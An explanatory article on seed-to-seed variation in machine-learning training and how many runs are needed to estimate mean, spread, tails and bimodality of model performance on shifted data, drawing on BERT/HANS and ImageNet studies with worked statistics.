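# How many training runs are needed to characterize a model's behavior under distribution shift

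## What varies between training runs

A training run is one complete run of the procedure that produces a machine-learning model. Almost every such procedure uses random numbers, which are fixed for a given run by a single number called the seed. If a developer changes only the seed and keeps the same code, data and settings, the new model will have different weights and give somewhat different answers. The two models usually score about the same on in-distribution (ID) data, which comes from the same source as the training data, but they can differ a great deal on out-of-distribution (OOD) or shifted data, which comes from another source, such as a new camera or another hospital. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) one hundred copies of the language model BERT. The copies had very similar accuracy on ordinary test data but differed widely on a test built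 to examine how they handled sentence structure.

Most developers judge how their method behaves on shifted data from either one trained model or three, and many publish without asking whether that is enough. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and found results from more than one training run for three of them. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that the most common number of repetitions in that field was one. Of the 83 studies that included some form of repetition, 32 gave any measure of how much the results varied.

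Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, uses "configuration" to mean everything that training requires besides the seed: the dataset, the network architecture, and the optimization algorithm and its settings. A trained model is one draw from the collection of models that its configuration can produce, and the difficulty is describing that collection from a few draws.

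### Where the randomness comes from

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The program first fills the weights with random values. It then shuffles the training examples, usually again before each epoch (one full pass through the data), and processes them in small batches. For images, it often flips or crops each example at random (data augmentation). Many procedures also use dropout, which sets a random part of the network's internal outputs to zero at each step to guard against memorizing the training set. Not every run includes all of these. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an earlier run, and in the speech models of *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) the seed could affect only data order and dropout.

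Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, identify hardware arithmetic as another source of variation, one that no seed controls. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums over thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the pieces can change from one execution to the next. Developers can prevent this variation by using deterministic routines. Summers and Dinneen report that this reduces speed by about 15 percent for the Nvidia library they tested, while DeepSeek describes deterministic routines with minimal overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports that repeating six training runs of game-playing agents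 with their original seeds reproduced the final weights bit for bit.

A fixed seed is guaranteed to reproduce a training run only on the same machine and in the same software environment. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different random sequences from the same seed, and that conventional data loaders change the order of the training data when the number of parallel workers changes. Someone else who trains with a published seed may therefore get a different model.

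Differences as small as a rounding error can change the model that training produces. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier twice, changing only one initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three epochs one model was 41 percent accurate and the other 31 percent. By the end both were about 90 percent accurate, but they were different models. Over many repetitions, such one-bit changes caused nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined. Because training amplifies any small difference, nobody can predict from a seed what kind of model it will give, so it is reasonable to treat each run as a random draw even when the computation is fully deterministic.

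A developer has no reason to prefer one seed to another before seeing the results. A hyperparameter is a setting that a developer picks because some values work better than others, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. A good learning rate will probably be good again next time. The search for good hyperparameters still involves some luck, which *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats as a separate source of variation. The paper does the same for the choice of training data, since another sample from the same source would have produced a different model. Whether data sampling counts as variation between runs depends on what the developer means to hold fixed. Jordan uses the same training set in every run, whereas Choi and colleagues let each run draw its examples from a fixed larger pool,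 so their seed covers part of the data sampling too.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well in-distribution but behave differently on other data. The developer selects on in-distribution performance, which does not distinguish these models, so an arbitrary detail determines which one training produces.

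The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on and D is the number of days the person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so different pairs of β and D can fit them equally well. For example, a β of 0.4 per day with a D of 5 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 10. By the standard formula for this model, the first pair implies that about 15 percent of the population is ill at the peak, and the second about 30 percent. The fitting program returns different pairs depending on the value of D at which it starts its search. D'Amour and colleagues obtained forecast peaks that were orders of magnitude apart in this way.

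A model can also fail on shifted data for a more familiar reason: it learned a shortcut that improves ID accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. For example, doctors sometimes draw surgical ink around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and a classifier that relies on the ink will do well on photographs from the same clinics. Because the shortcut improves ID accuracy, every run should learn it and do badly on photographs without ink. Under underspecification, only some runs learn a harmful shortcut. A developer with a single failed model cannot tell which kind of failure occurred.

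D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with different random seeds, confirm that the in-distribution scores are nearly equal, and then apply stress tests, which probe properties that ordinary test sets miss. Some stress tests compute the score separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a shifted distribution, such as blurred photographs. Contrastive tests alter a single input in a way that should not matter and check whether the answer changes. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. On a type of camera absent from the training data, their performance varied more between seeds than standard validation would suggest.

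ID scores may not even help identify the models that do better under shift. D'Amour and colleagues fitted 1,000 linear models to a mostly British population to predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models differed in which of many nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used, not in their random seed. The rank correlation between accuracy on British and on non-British test subjects was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

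### What a score is made of

A simple equation keeps the pieces apart. Let Sᵣ be the score of run r on some test. Then

Sᵣ = μ + aᵣ + eᵣ

The configuration mean μ is the average score over all the models the configuration could produce, on an unlimited supply of test data. The run effect aᵣ is how much better or worse the model from run r really is than that average. The last term, eᵣ, is test-set noise, the error from measuring on a finite set of examples. Each test distribution has its own μ and its own run effects. A structural failure shows up as a low μ on shifted data. Underspecification shows up as run effects that are small on ID data and large on shifted data.

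If run effects and noise are unrelated, their variances add, so the scores vary more than the models do. Jordan proves the general version for error rates, showing that the variance between runs on a test set is larger on average than the variance in their true error.

Bouthillier and colleagues model the noise in an accuracy score with a binomial distribution. A model with true accuracy p, tested on n independent examples, has a noise standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80 percent accuracy, that is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.4 points with 10,000. The formula describes how much one model's score would vary across fresh test sets. Runs normally share a test set, so one that happens to be easy raises all their scores together, and extra runs won't reveal this. Because some examples are easy or hard for every run, the noise that separates the runs is also smaller than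 the formula gives.

The share of the measured variation between seeds that comes from evaluation noise differs from case to case. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured the prediction error of small language models across seeds and subtracted the noise from the finite validation set. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.00063 and the remaining seed effect had a standard deviation of 0.00267, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?*, evaluation noise made up 16 percent of the variance between seeds in final test success for one type of agent and 37 percent for another, but about three quarters of the variance in some other measures.

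### Mean, spread and confidence interval

Suppose that a developer trains one configuration five times and gets these (invented) scores.

| Run | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.1 | 67 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 59 |
| 3 | 89.9 | 66 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 73 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 65 |

The OOD scores have a mean of 66 and differ from it by 1, −7, 0, 7 and −1 points. The squares of these differences add up to 100. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 25, and the square root of 25 gives a standard deviation of 5 points. This is the seed spread, the typical distance of a run from the average run. The same calculation gives 0.16 points for the ID scores.

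With 2,000 OOD test examples, the noise is about 1 point by the coin-toss formula, far too little to explain a spread of 5 points. With 10,000 ID examples, the noise is 0.3 points, which is more than the observed spread, so the ID scores are little evidence that the five models differ in ID accuracy.

The standard error measures how far the average of these five runs is likely to be from the average of all possible runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, so halving it takes four times as many runs. A 95 percent confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. For five runs the multiple, which comes from Student's t-distribution, is 2.78, giving 66 ± 6.2, or roughly 60 to 72. The multiple is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard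 deviation, and for three runs it rises to 4.30. If the developer repeated the five-run experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true mean on that test set, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Two of the five scores lie outside the interval, which is not a problem because the interval estimates the mean, not the score of the next run.

Real cases look similar. *Sherpa* (2026), on training language models to teach, reports out-of-distribution accuracies of 65.1, 61.5 and 66.7 percent for three seeds, with a mean of 64.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. By the calculation above, the 95 percent interval for the mean is about 58 to 71 percent.

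The number of runs in these formulas is the number of independently trained models. Five models tested on 2,000 examples each provide five observations of the configuration, not 10,000, because all the answers from one model share its run effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number and computing the statistics from those numbers.

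### Four questions about a configuration

Developers often want only the mean across runs, and the standard error shows how precisely the runs estimate it. Adding runs narrows the interval around the mean but does not reduce the variation between the models.

The spread across seeds measures how much the models vary. In the example, the estimated spread of 5 points comes almost entirely from the runs that scored 59 and 73, and a second set of five runs could easily give a much smaller or larger estimate.

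The bad tail is even harder to estimate. A user may want to know how bad the worst one in twenty models is, or how often a run falls below some acceptable level, but five runs will usually include none from the worst twentieth. The mean is not a substitute for measuring the tail. Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained one configuration of a detector for false statements in AI-generated answers. Most runs reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of about 97 percent, while about one in five fell below 70 percent, some of them near chance. The mean was 88 percent, but almost none of the models had that score. More runs would make the estimate of the mean more precise, but would tell the user about failures only if someone counted them.

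Comparing two methods combines the uncertainty of both. If a rival to the invented configuration averaged 69 over five runs with the same spread, the gap of 3 points would have a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.2²), about 3.2, which is larger than the gap. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared variants of an image-recognition system over three seeds each. One pair differed by 0.1 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.6 to +0.8, so either variant could be the better one. Using the same seeds for both methods does not solve the problem. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström note in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) that one seed may affect two methods quite differently, so a lucky seed for one need not be lucky for the other.

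### A configuration or a finished model

Ferrer and colleagues distinguish evaluating a "system", which is already trained and frozen, from evaluating a "method", which people will train again. A hospital about to install one particular model is evaluating a system. The effect of the training run is already fixed, and further runs would only produce other models. The hospital needs to test its model well on data that resembles its own patients and equipment, and to report an interval for test-set noise. Ferrer and colleagues obtain the interval by bootstrapping: they draw new test sets at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, recompute the score on each, and take the range that contains most of the results. For a method, they also train with several seeds, bootstrap the test set for each model and pool the scores.

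An interval that reflects measurement noise in one model looks the same in print as one that reflects variation between training runs. The two are especially easy to confuse for language models, which usually generate text partly at random and so have an evaluation seed as well as a training seed. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation of one fixed model typically moved its score by only 0.006 on the larger test suites (on a scale from 0 to 1). This shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not how much the score would change with another training run. Scores varied more between training runs than between repeated evaluations.

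Choi and colleagues describe fine-tuning services that run one training setup on each customer's data, and organizations that retrain whenever new data arrives. These users deploy models from new runs, so the published model's score does not describe what they deploy. A failed detector may flag no answers, which looks the same as finding nothing wrong. These users need the failure rate across runs to decide whether to adopt the setup, and a test of each new model to decide whether to deploy it.

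## One hundred BERT models: measuring the spread

Google released the language model BERT in 2018. To adapt it to a task, developers usually put a small classifier on top and train the two together on examples of the task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT weights and made three passes through the same data. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples differed. McCoy and colleagues expected that repeating the pretraining too would produce still more variation.

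The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. On 9,815 MNLI examples held back from training, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of the examples. Every model got 6,526 of the examples right, and every model got another 526 wrong.

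### The HANS test

A model can do well on MNLI with little grasp of grammar, because a hypothesis that shares its words with the premise usually follows from it. HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built in 2019, checks whether a model relies on any of three shortcuts (the paper calls them heuristics):

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" would then imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".
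- **Subsequence:** the premise implies any unbroken string of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

For each of the three shortcuts, HANS has some examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and others where it gives the wrong one, which makes six categories. Each category contains five types of sentence. The only possible answers are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

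| Test | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence, shortcut right | 98 | 100 | 99 | under 0.5 |
| Constituent, shortcut right | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
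| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Accuracy varied widely from run to run only where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. On sentences that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer above, the worst model got none right, the best got 66 percent, and the average was 19 percent. Where the subsequence and constituent shortcuts give the wrong answer, nearly all the models used them anyway and failed. Where a shortcut gives the right answer, every model scored above 90 percent, because a model does well there whether it uses the shortcut or works out the grammar.

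Averaging within a category hides some of the variation. One type of example in the constituent category pairs a premise such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" with the hypothesis "The senators ran". Accuracy on this type ranged from 14 to 70 percent across runs. The category average varied much less because this type makes up only a fifth of the category and nearly all the models did badly on the rest.

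McCoy and colleagues describe three earlier studies that found similar variation on artificial tasks. Weber and colleagues (2018) trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99 percent in-distribution, but on one shifted test their accuracy ranged from near 0 to over 90 percent. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained 100 networks of each of six types on data that fitted two rules. Some types learned the same rule every time, while others learned one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest. Liška and colleagues (2018) trained 5,000 networks to combine lookup tables, and only a small number could handle new combinations. In all three studies, the researchers had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. Nobody had done this with MNLI, so the BERT result showed that ordinary training data can also produce such variation.

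### Two groups of models

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked whether the good and bad models had reached different kinds of solution. They mixed the weights of pairs of the 100 models in varying proportions, giving αA + (1 − α)B for models with weights A and B, and measured each mixture's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) on MNLI. For some pairs, the loss stayed low all the way from one model to the other, but for others it rose in between, which means that a barrier separates the two solutions.

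Juneja and colleagues used the size of these barriers to split the models into groups of 12 and 88. The 12 treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. They averaged 9.6 percent on the difficult lexical-overlap category, while the 88 averaged 30.1 percent, although the groups were only half a point apart on MNLI. Longer training would probably not have moved the 12 into the better group. In a similar experiment on recognizing paraphrases, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the other group, but those deep inside a group stayed there.

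Differences between the two groups account for only about 30 percent of the variance, and the other 70 percent is between models of the same group. The group means are 20.5 points apart, which contributes a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5², or about 44. The standard deviations within the groups, 11.0 and 3.3 points, contribute 0.88 × 11.0² + 0.12 × 3.3², or about 108. The total of 152 gives a standard deviation of 12.3, close to the measured 12. Juneja and colleagues also note that models close to the boundary between the groups behave a little like those on the other side, and that RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, shows no clear groups.

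Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network good and bad models differ. They took the ten best and ten worst models on lexical overlap and joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced MNLI accuracy if the join was in the early layers, but reduced it considerably if the join was in the last quarter. Joining two good models or two bad ones reduced accuracy little at any layer. The difference between good and bad models can therefore be detected on in-distribution data by looking inside the models. However, Brown and colleagues had already used HANS to choose the two sets, and they did not try to sort the 80 models in between.

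### How much of the distribution a few runs cover

A developer with a single BERT model could have reported almost any accuracy between 0 and 66 percent on the subject-object swaps. The same problem arises in other fields. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) trained probabilistic prediction models 50 times at each of several training-set sizes. At the worst size for one method, a single run had a 14 percent chance of falling within 10 percent of the 50-run average.

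With several runs, developers often report the lowest and highest scores. How much of the distribution lies between them has a simple answer that does not depend on the distribution's shape. Suppose that a developer has trained n models and trains one more. All n + 1 scores come from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It is the lowest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the highest with the same probability. The chance that it falls inside the range of the first n is therefore

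1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is also the average share of the distribution that the range covers, which is 50 percent for 3 runs, 82 percent for 10 and 98 percent for 100. These figures hold as long as the runs are independent and ties are rare. A particular set of runs can cover much less than the average, and about one in ten sets of three runs covers less than a fifth of the distribution.

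The range also widens with more runs, even though the models are no more variable. If scores follow a bell curve, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations for 3 runs, 3.1 for 10 and 5.0 for 100. The BERT models had a standard deviation of 12 points on lexical overlap, so those ranges would be about 20, 37 and 60 points (the actual range over 100 models was 50). A range from 3 runs should therefore not be compared with a range from 100. Estimating low quantiles, such as the score that only 5 percent of runs fall below, takes still more runs.

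### How precisely runs measure the spread

The standard deviation does not grow with the number of runs in this way, but an estimate from only a few runs is poor. Let s be the estimate from n runs and σ the true value. If scores are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Let L and U be the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of that distribution. The 95 percent confidence interval for σ then runs from s√((n − 1)/U) to s√((n − 1)/L), so for a given n its ends are fixed multiples of s.

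| Runs | Average share of the distribution inside the range | 95% interval for σ, as multiples of s | Interval if s is 12 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6 to 75 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.60 to 2.9 | 7 to 34 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 22 |
| 50 | 96% | 0.84 to 1.25 | 10 to 15 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.88 to 1.16 | 11 to 14 |

The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because a few runs can easily score close together by chance, which makes the estimate too small. Three similar scores are therefore weak evidence that a configuration is stable. Evidence that one method is more stable than another is weaker still, since both estimates are uncertain. With five runs per method, the usual test detects a difference at the 5 percent level only if one standard deviation is at least about 3.1 times the other. With ten runs per method, the required ratio falls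 to about 2.

For larger n, the standard error of s is approximately σ/√(2(n − 1)). Setting this to a tenth of σ gives 2(n − 1) = 100, so a relative error of 10 percent takes about 50 runs. The standard error of the mean, σ/√n, falls to a tenth of σ only at 100 runs, but many questions about the mean need less precision. Ten runs of the BERT models would give a standard error of 12/√10, or about 4 points, which is enough to tell that the average accuracy on lexical overlap is well below 50 percent.

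All of this assumes a bell curve, and scores on shifted data often don't follow one. On the subject-object swaps, the BERT models had a mean of 19 percent and a standard deviation of 17 points. A bell curve with those values would give 13 percent of the models scores below zero. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which a program could prove that small changes would not alter the model's answer. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8 points and the gap between best and worst was 83 points. The interval in the table would put the true standard deviation between about 20 and 53 points, but scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50.

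The effect of the distribution's shape depends on its kurtosis κ. This is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴, and it is large when a few runs lie very far from the rest. For a reasonably large number of runs, the relative error of s is about

½√((κ − 1)/n)

A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 25(κ − 1) runs. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, which gives the 50 runs above. If scores are spread evenly between two limits, the kurtosis is 1.8 and 20 runs are enough. At a kurtosis of 6, the number rises to 125. If 5 percent of runs fail completely and the others all get the same score, the kurtosis is about 18 and the developer needs more than 400 runs. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample contains, and 50 runs might easily include none or five.

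### Results with two peaks

At the other extreme, two narrow peaks of equal size have a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A modest number of runs is then enough to estimate the standard deviation very well, but the standard deviation is not very useful, because it gives the typical distance from a mean that no model comes near. A reader who sees only the mean and standard deviation will probably imagine a single peak.

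In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites from screenshots to click a filter on a copy of a job site. Over ten runs, about 40 percent of the models clustered near a success rate of 9 percent and the others near 80 percent. A distribution with these two peaks has a mean of about 52 percent and a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 17 to 87 percent, which excludes the lower peak. Sahu and Pandey instead report the average of the middle half of the scores, 56 percent, which also falls between the peaks.

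An earlier draft of their paper had concluded, after no successes in 14 tests, that training could not teach the agent this click. Five new runs then gave success rates of 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent. The paper reports their standard deviation as 35 points, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample divides by one less, which gives 39.

A few runs cannot reliably show whether a model's scores have two peaks. For example, the three training runs in *Projected Distillation* scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 percent on a set of mathematics problems. The low score could belong to a second peak of failed runs, or all three scores could come from a single broad distribution. Hartigan's dip test measures how far the observed scores are from the closest distribution with only one peak. For the website agent, the test gave a p-value of 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with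 ten. Sahu and Pandey treat 0.07 as low enough to reject a single peak, although it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A separate comparison of statistical models did support two peaks.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, having trained between 80 and 250 models per setting. In one experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions for a sentence such as "The man who is tall can swim", where the correct question begins with "can". On a shifted test set of such sentences, most six-layer models scored 100 percent and some scored 0, while the scores of three-layer models formed a single peak around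 70 percent. A mean of 70 percent could therefore come from models that all score near 70 percent, or from a mixture in which seven in ten score 100 percent and the rest score 0.

The choice of summary statistic can also change what a developer concludes about larger models. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the mean and the share of models above 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained one model of each size might well see the jump and conclude that the ability requires a certain size, even though some smaller models had already acquired it.

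Zhao and colleagues found that the two peaks remained when they measured loss, which gives partial credit. They checked this because accuracy could create the peaks artificially by counting an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, by resetting part of the last layers at random 80 times and training further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter version had two peaks in its loss on the questions (p < 0.001), but only one in its general training loss. Resetting a few layers takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it may not produce the same variation.

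Model size affects how often runs fail. With the same training mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 learned to answer in the required format in every run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent. A much larger model can also fail in some runs when the task is hard for it, as the website agent did.

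Differences in training settings, as well as the seed, can produce distinct groups of models. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small classifiers to recognize correctly nested brackets. All reached at least 99 percent accuracy in-distribution, but on shifted data they fell into three groups. One checked the nesting, another only counted the brackets, and a small third group used only the first symbol. However, the study varied the network's depth and other settings as well as the seed, and the first-symbol group consisted entirely of one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Pooling results from different configurations can thus produce peaks that no single configuration would have. The choice of training data also affects the spread. When Sahu and Pandey drew their training sets from one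 batch of recordings instead of collecting a new batch for each, the standard deviation halved and none of 24 runs failed.

For results with two peaks, the useful numbers are the share of runs in each peak and the typical score there. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports such a share, using up to 30 seeds per configuration. It counts a run as successful if the model gets all 2,048 examples of a shifted test right at any regular check during training, even if it later gets worse. Estimating a share precisely takes many runs. If six of ten runs succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is 26 to 88 percent. With 30 runs, the standard error of a share near one half is still about 9 percentage points.

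## Repeated ImageNet training: real differences and test-set noise

The BERT models differed too much on HANS for the differences to be due to test-set noise. Image classifiers trained with different seeds often differ by only a few points, or a few tenths of a point, so some or all of the gap may be noise. Two studies of repeated training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, separated the noise from real differences between models.

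### Fifty networks and damaged photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), 30 times from the same weights, which had been pretrained on 300 million other images. The BiT runs differed in both their seed and the method used to initialize the new weights (ten runs each with zeros, uniform random values and Gaussian random values), so the spread in their results does not reflect the seed alone.

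After confirming that the models' ID scores are nearly equal, D'Amour and colleagues run the stress tests and compare the spread in stress-test scores with the spread in ID scores or with the gaps between architectures. They also check whether ID accuracy predicts which models do well on the stress tests. Because noise alone would produce some spread, they look for evidence that some models are systematically better than others.

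One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial damage such as pixelation to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity, and the results below are for the most severe. The other test, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50 mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | BiT mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
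| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

On pixelated photographs, the ResNet-50 models' accuracy had a spread of 2.4 points, about 20 times their in-distribution spread. The validation set has 50,000 images, so the binomial formula gives a noise standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, and nearly all of the spread must come from real differences between the models. BiT was much more accurate on every damaged set, but its models varied more than the ResNet-50 models on the contrast test and on ObjectNet. Part of the reason may be that a ResNet-50 accuracy of 9 percent leaves little room to vary downward.

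### A permutation test for excess spread

The ResNet-50 spread on ObjectNet is only 0.2 points, which noise might explain. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread they would expect if errors fell at random among the models. A developer can carry out such a permutation test as follows:

1. For each image, record which of the 50 models classified it correctly.
2. Shuffle these results among the models, separately for each image. If 30 models were right about an image, 30 still are after the shuffle, but chance decides which ones.
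3. Work out the accuracy of each shuffled "model" and the standard deviation of the 50 accuracies.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times.
5. Count how often the shuffled standard deviation is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Shuffling leaves the difficulty of each image unchanged but removes any tendency of one model to be right more often than another. The spread after shuffling is therefore what noise alone would produce.

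On ObjectNet, the p-value was 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.000, to three decimals, for BiT, so some models really were better than others. On the ImageNet test set, the p-values were 0.203 and 0.474, respectively, so noise could easily have produced the whole spread in ID accuracy. Real differences in ID accuracy could still exist but be too small for 30 or 50 runs to reveal.

With ten models of each kind, D'Amour and colleagues still detected extra spread on images from an unfamiliar retinal camera (p = 0.007), but on skin photographs the p-value was below 0.05 for only one of four skin types. The true standard deviation could also be nearly twice a ten-run estimate, so these small experiments are better evidence that real differences exist than of their size.

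### What 50 runs reveal about a correlation

On every ImageNet-C test, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on damaged photographs included zero, so a developer could not count on the model with the highest validation score to also do best on those photographs. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with ID accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47, and 0.47 for BiT, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

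These intervals are wide because estimating a correlation precisely takes many runs. For a correlation r from n runs, the transformed value ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). When the measured correlation is zero, the 95% interval is ±0.63 for 10 runs, ±0.36 for 30 and ±0.28 for 50. Narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 385 runs. The ImageNet-C results are compatible with no relationship or a weak one.

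### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan used far more runs to find out how much of the ID spread is noise. He trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. He did 60,000 runs each at 0 (untrained), 4, 16 and 64 epochs. The standard deviation of test accuracy fell from 0.56 percentage points after 4 epochs to 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64. The 64-epoch models averaged 94.42 percent accuracy, but the best and worst were still 1.4 points apart.

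Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images to check whether the models with higher scores were really better. Among models trained for 64 epochs, the best one on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter of models on the first half beat the average there by roughly 0.27 points, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, but their advantage on the second half was only 0.02 points. A developer who kept retraining for a higher score on this test set would therefore gain almost nothing on new images of the same kind. After short training, a model that did well on one half usually did well on the other, so the differences between those models were largely real.

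### Independent errors

Jordan explains the ID spread of fully trained models with the hypothesis that each test image has its own error rate (the share of runs that get it wrong) and that a run's errors on different images are independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the 64-epoch models classified one image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, about 22.0 percent of models (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right, and 21.8 percent did. Of nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the prediction by 2 percentage points or more.

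Under this hypothesis, each image is a biased coin that every run tosses again. If εᵢ is the error rate on image i, the variance of the test score is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An image that every run gets right or every run gets wrong adds nothing to this sum, so the binomial formula overstates the variance between these runs by a factor of about 2.5.

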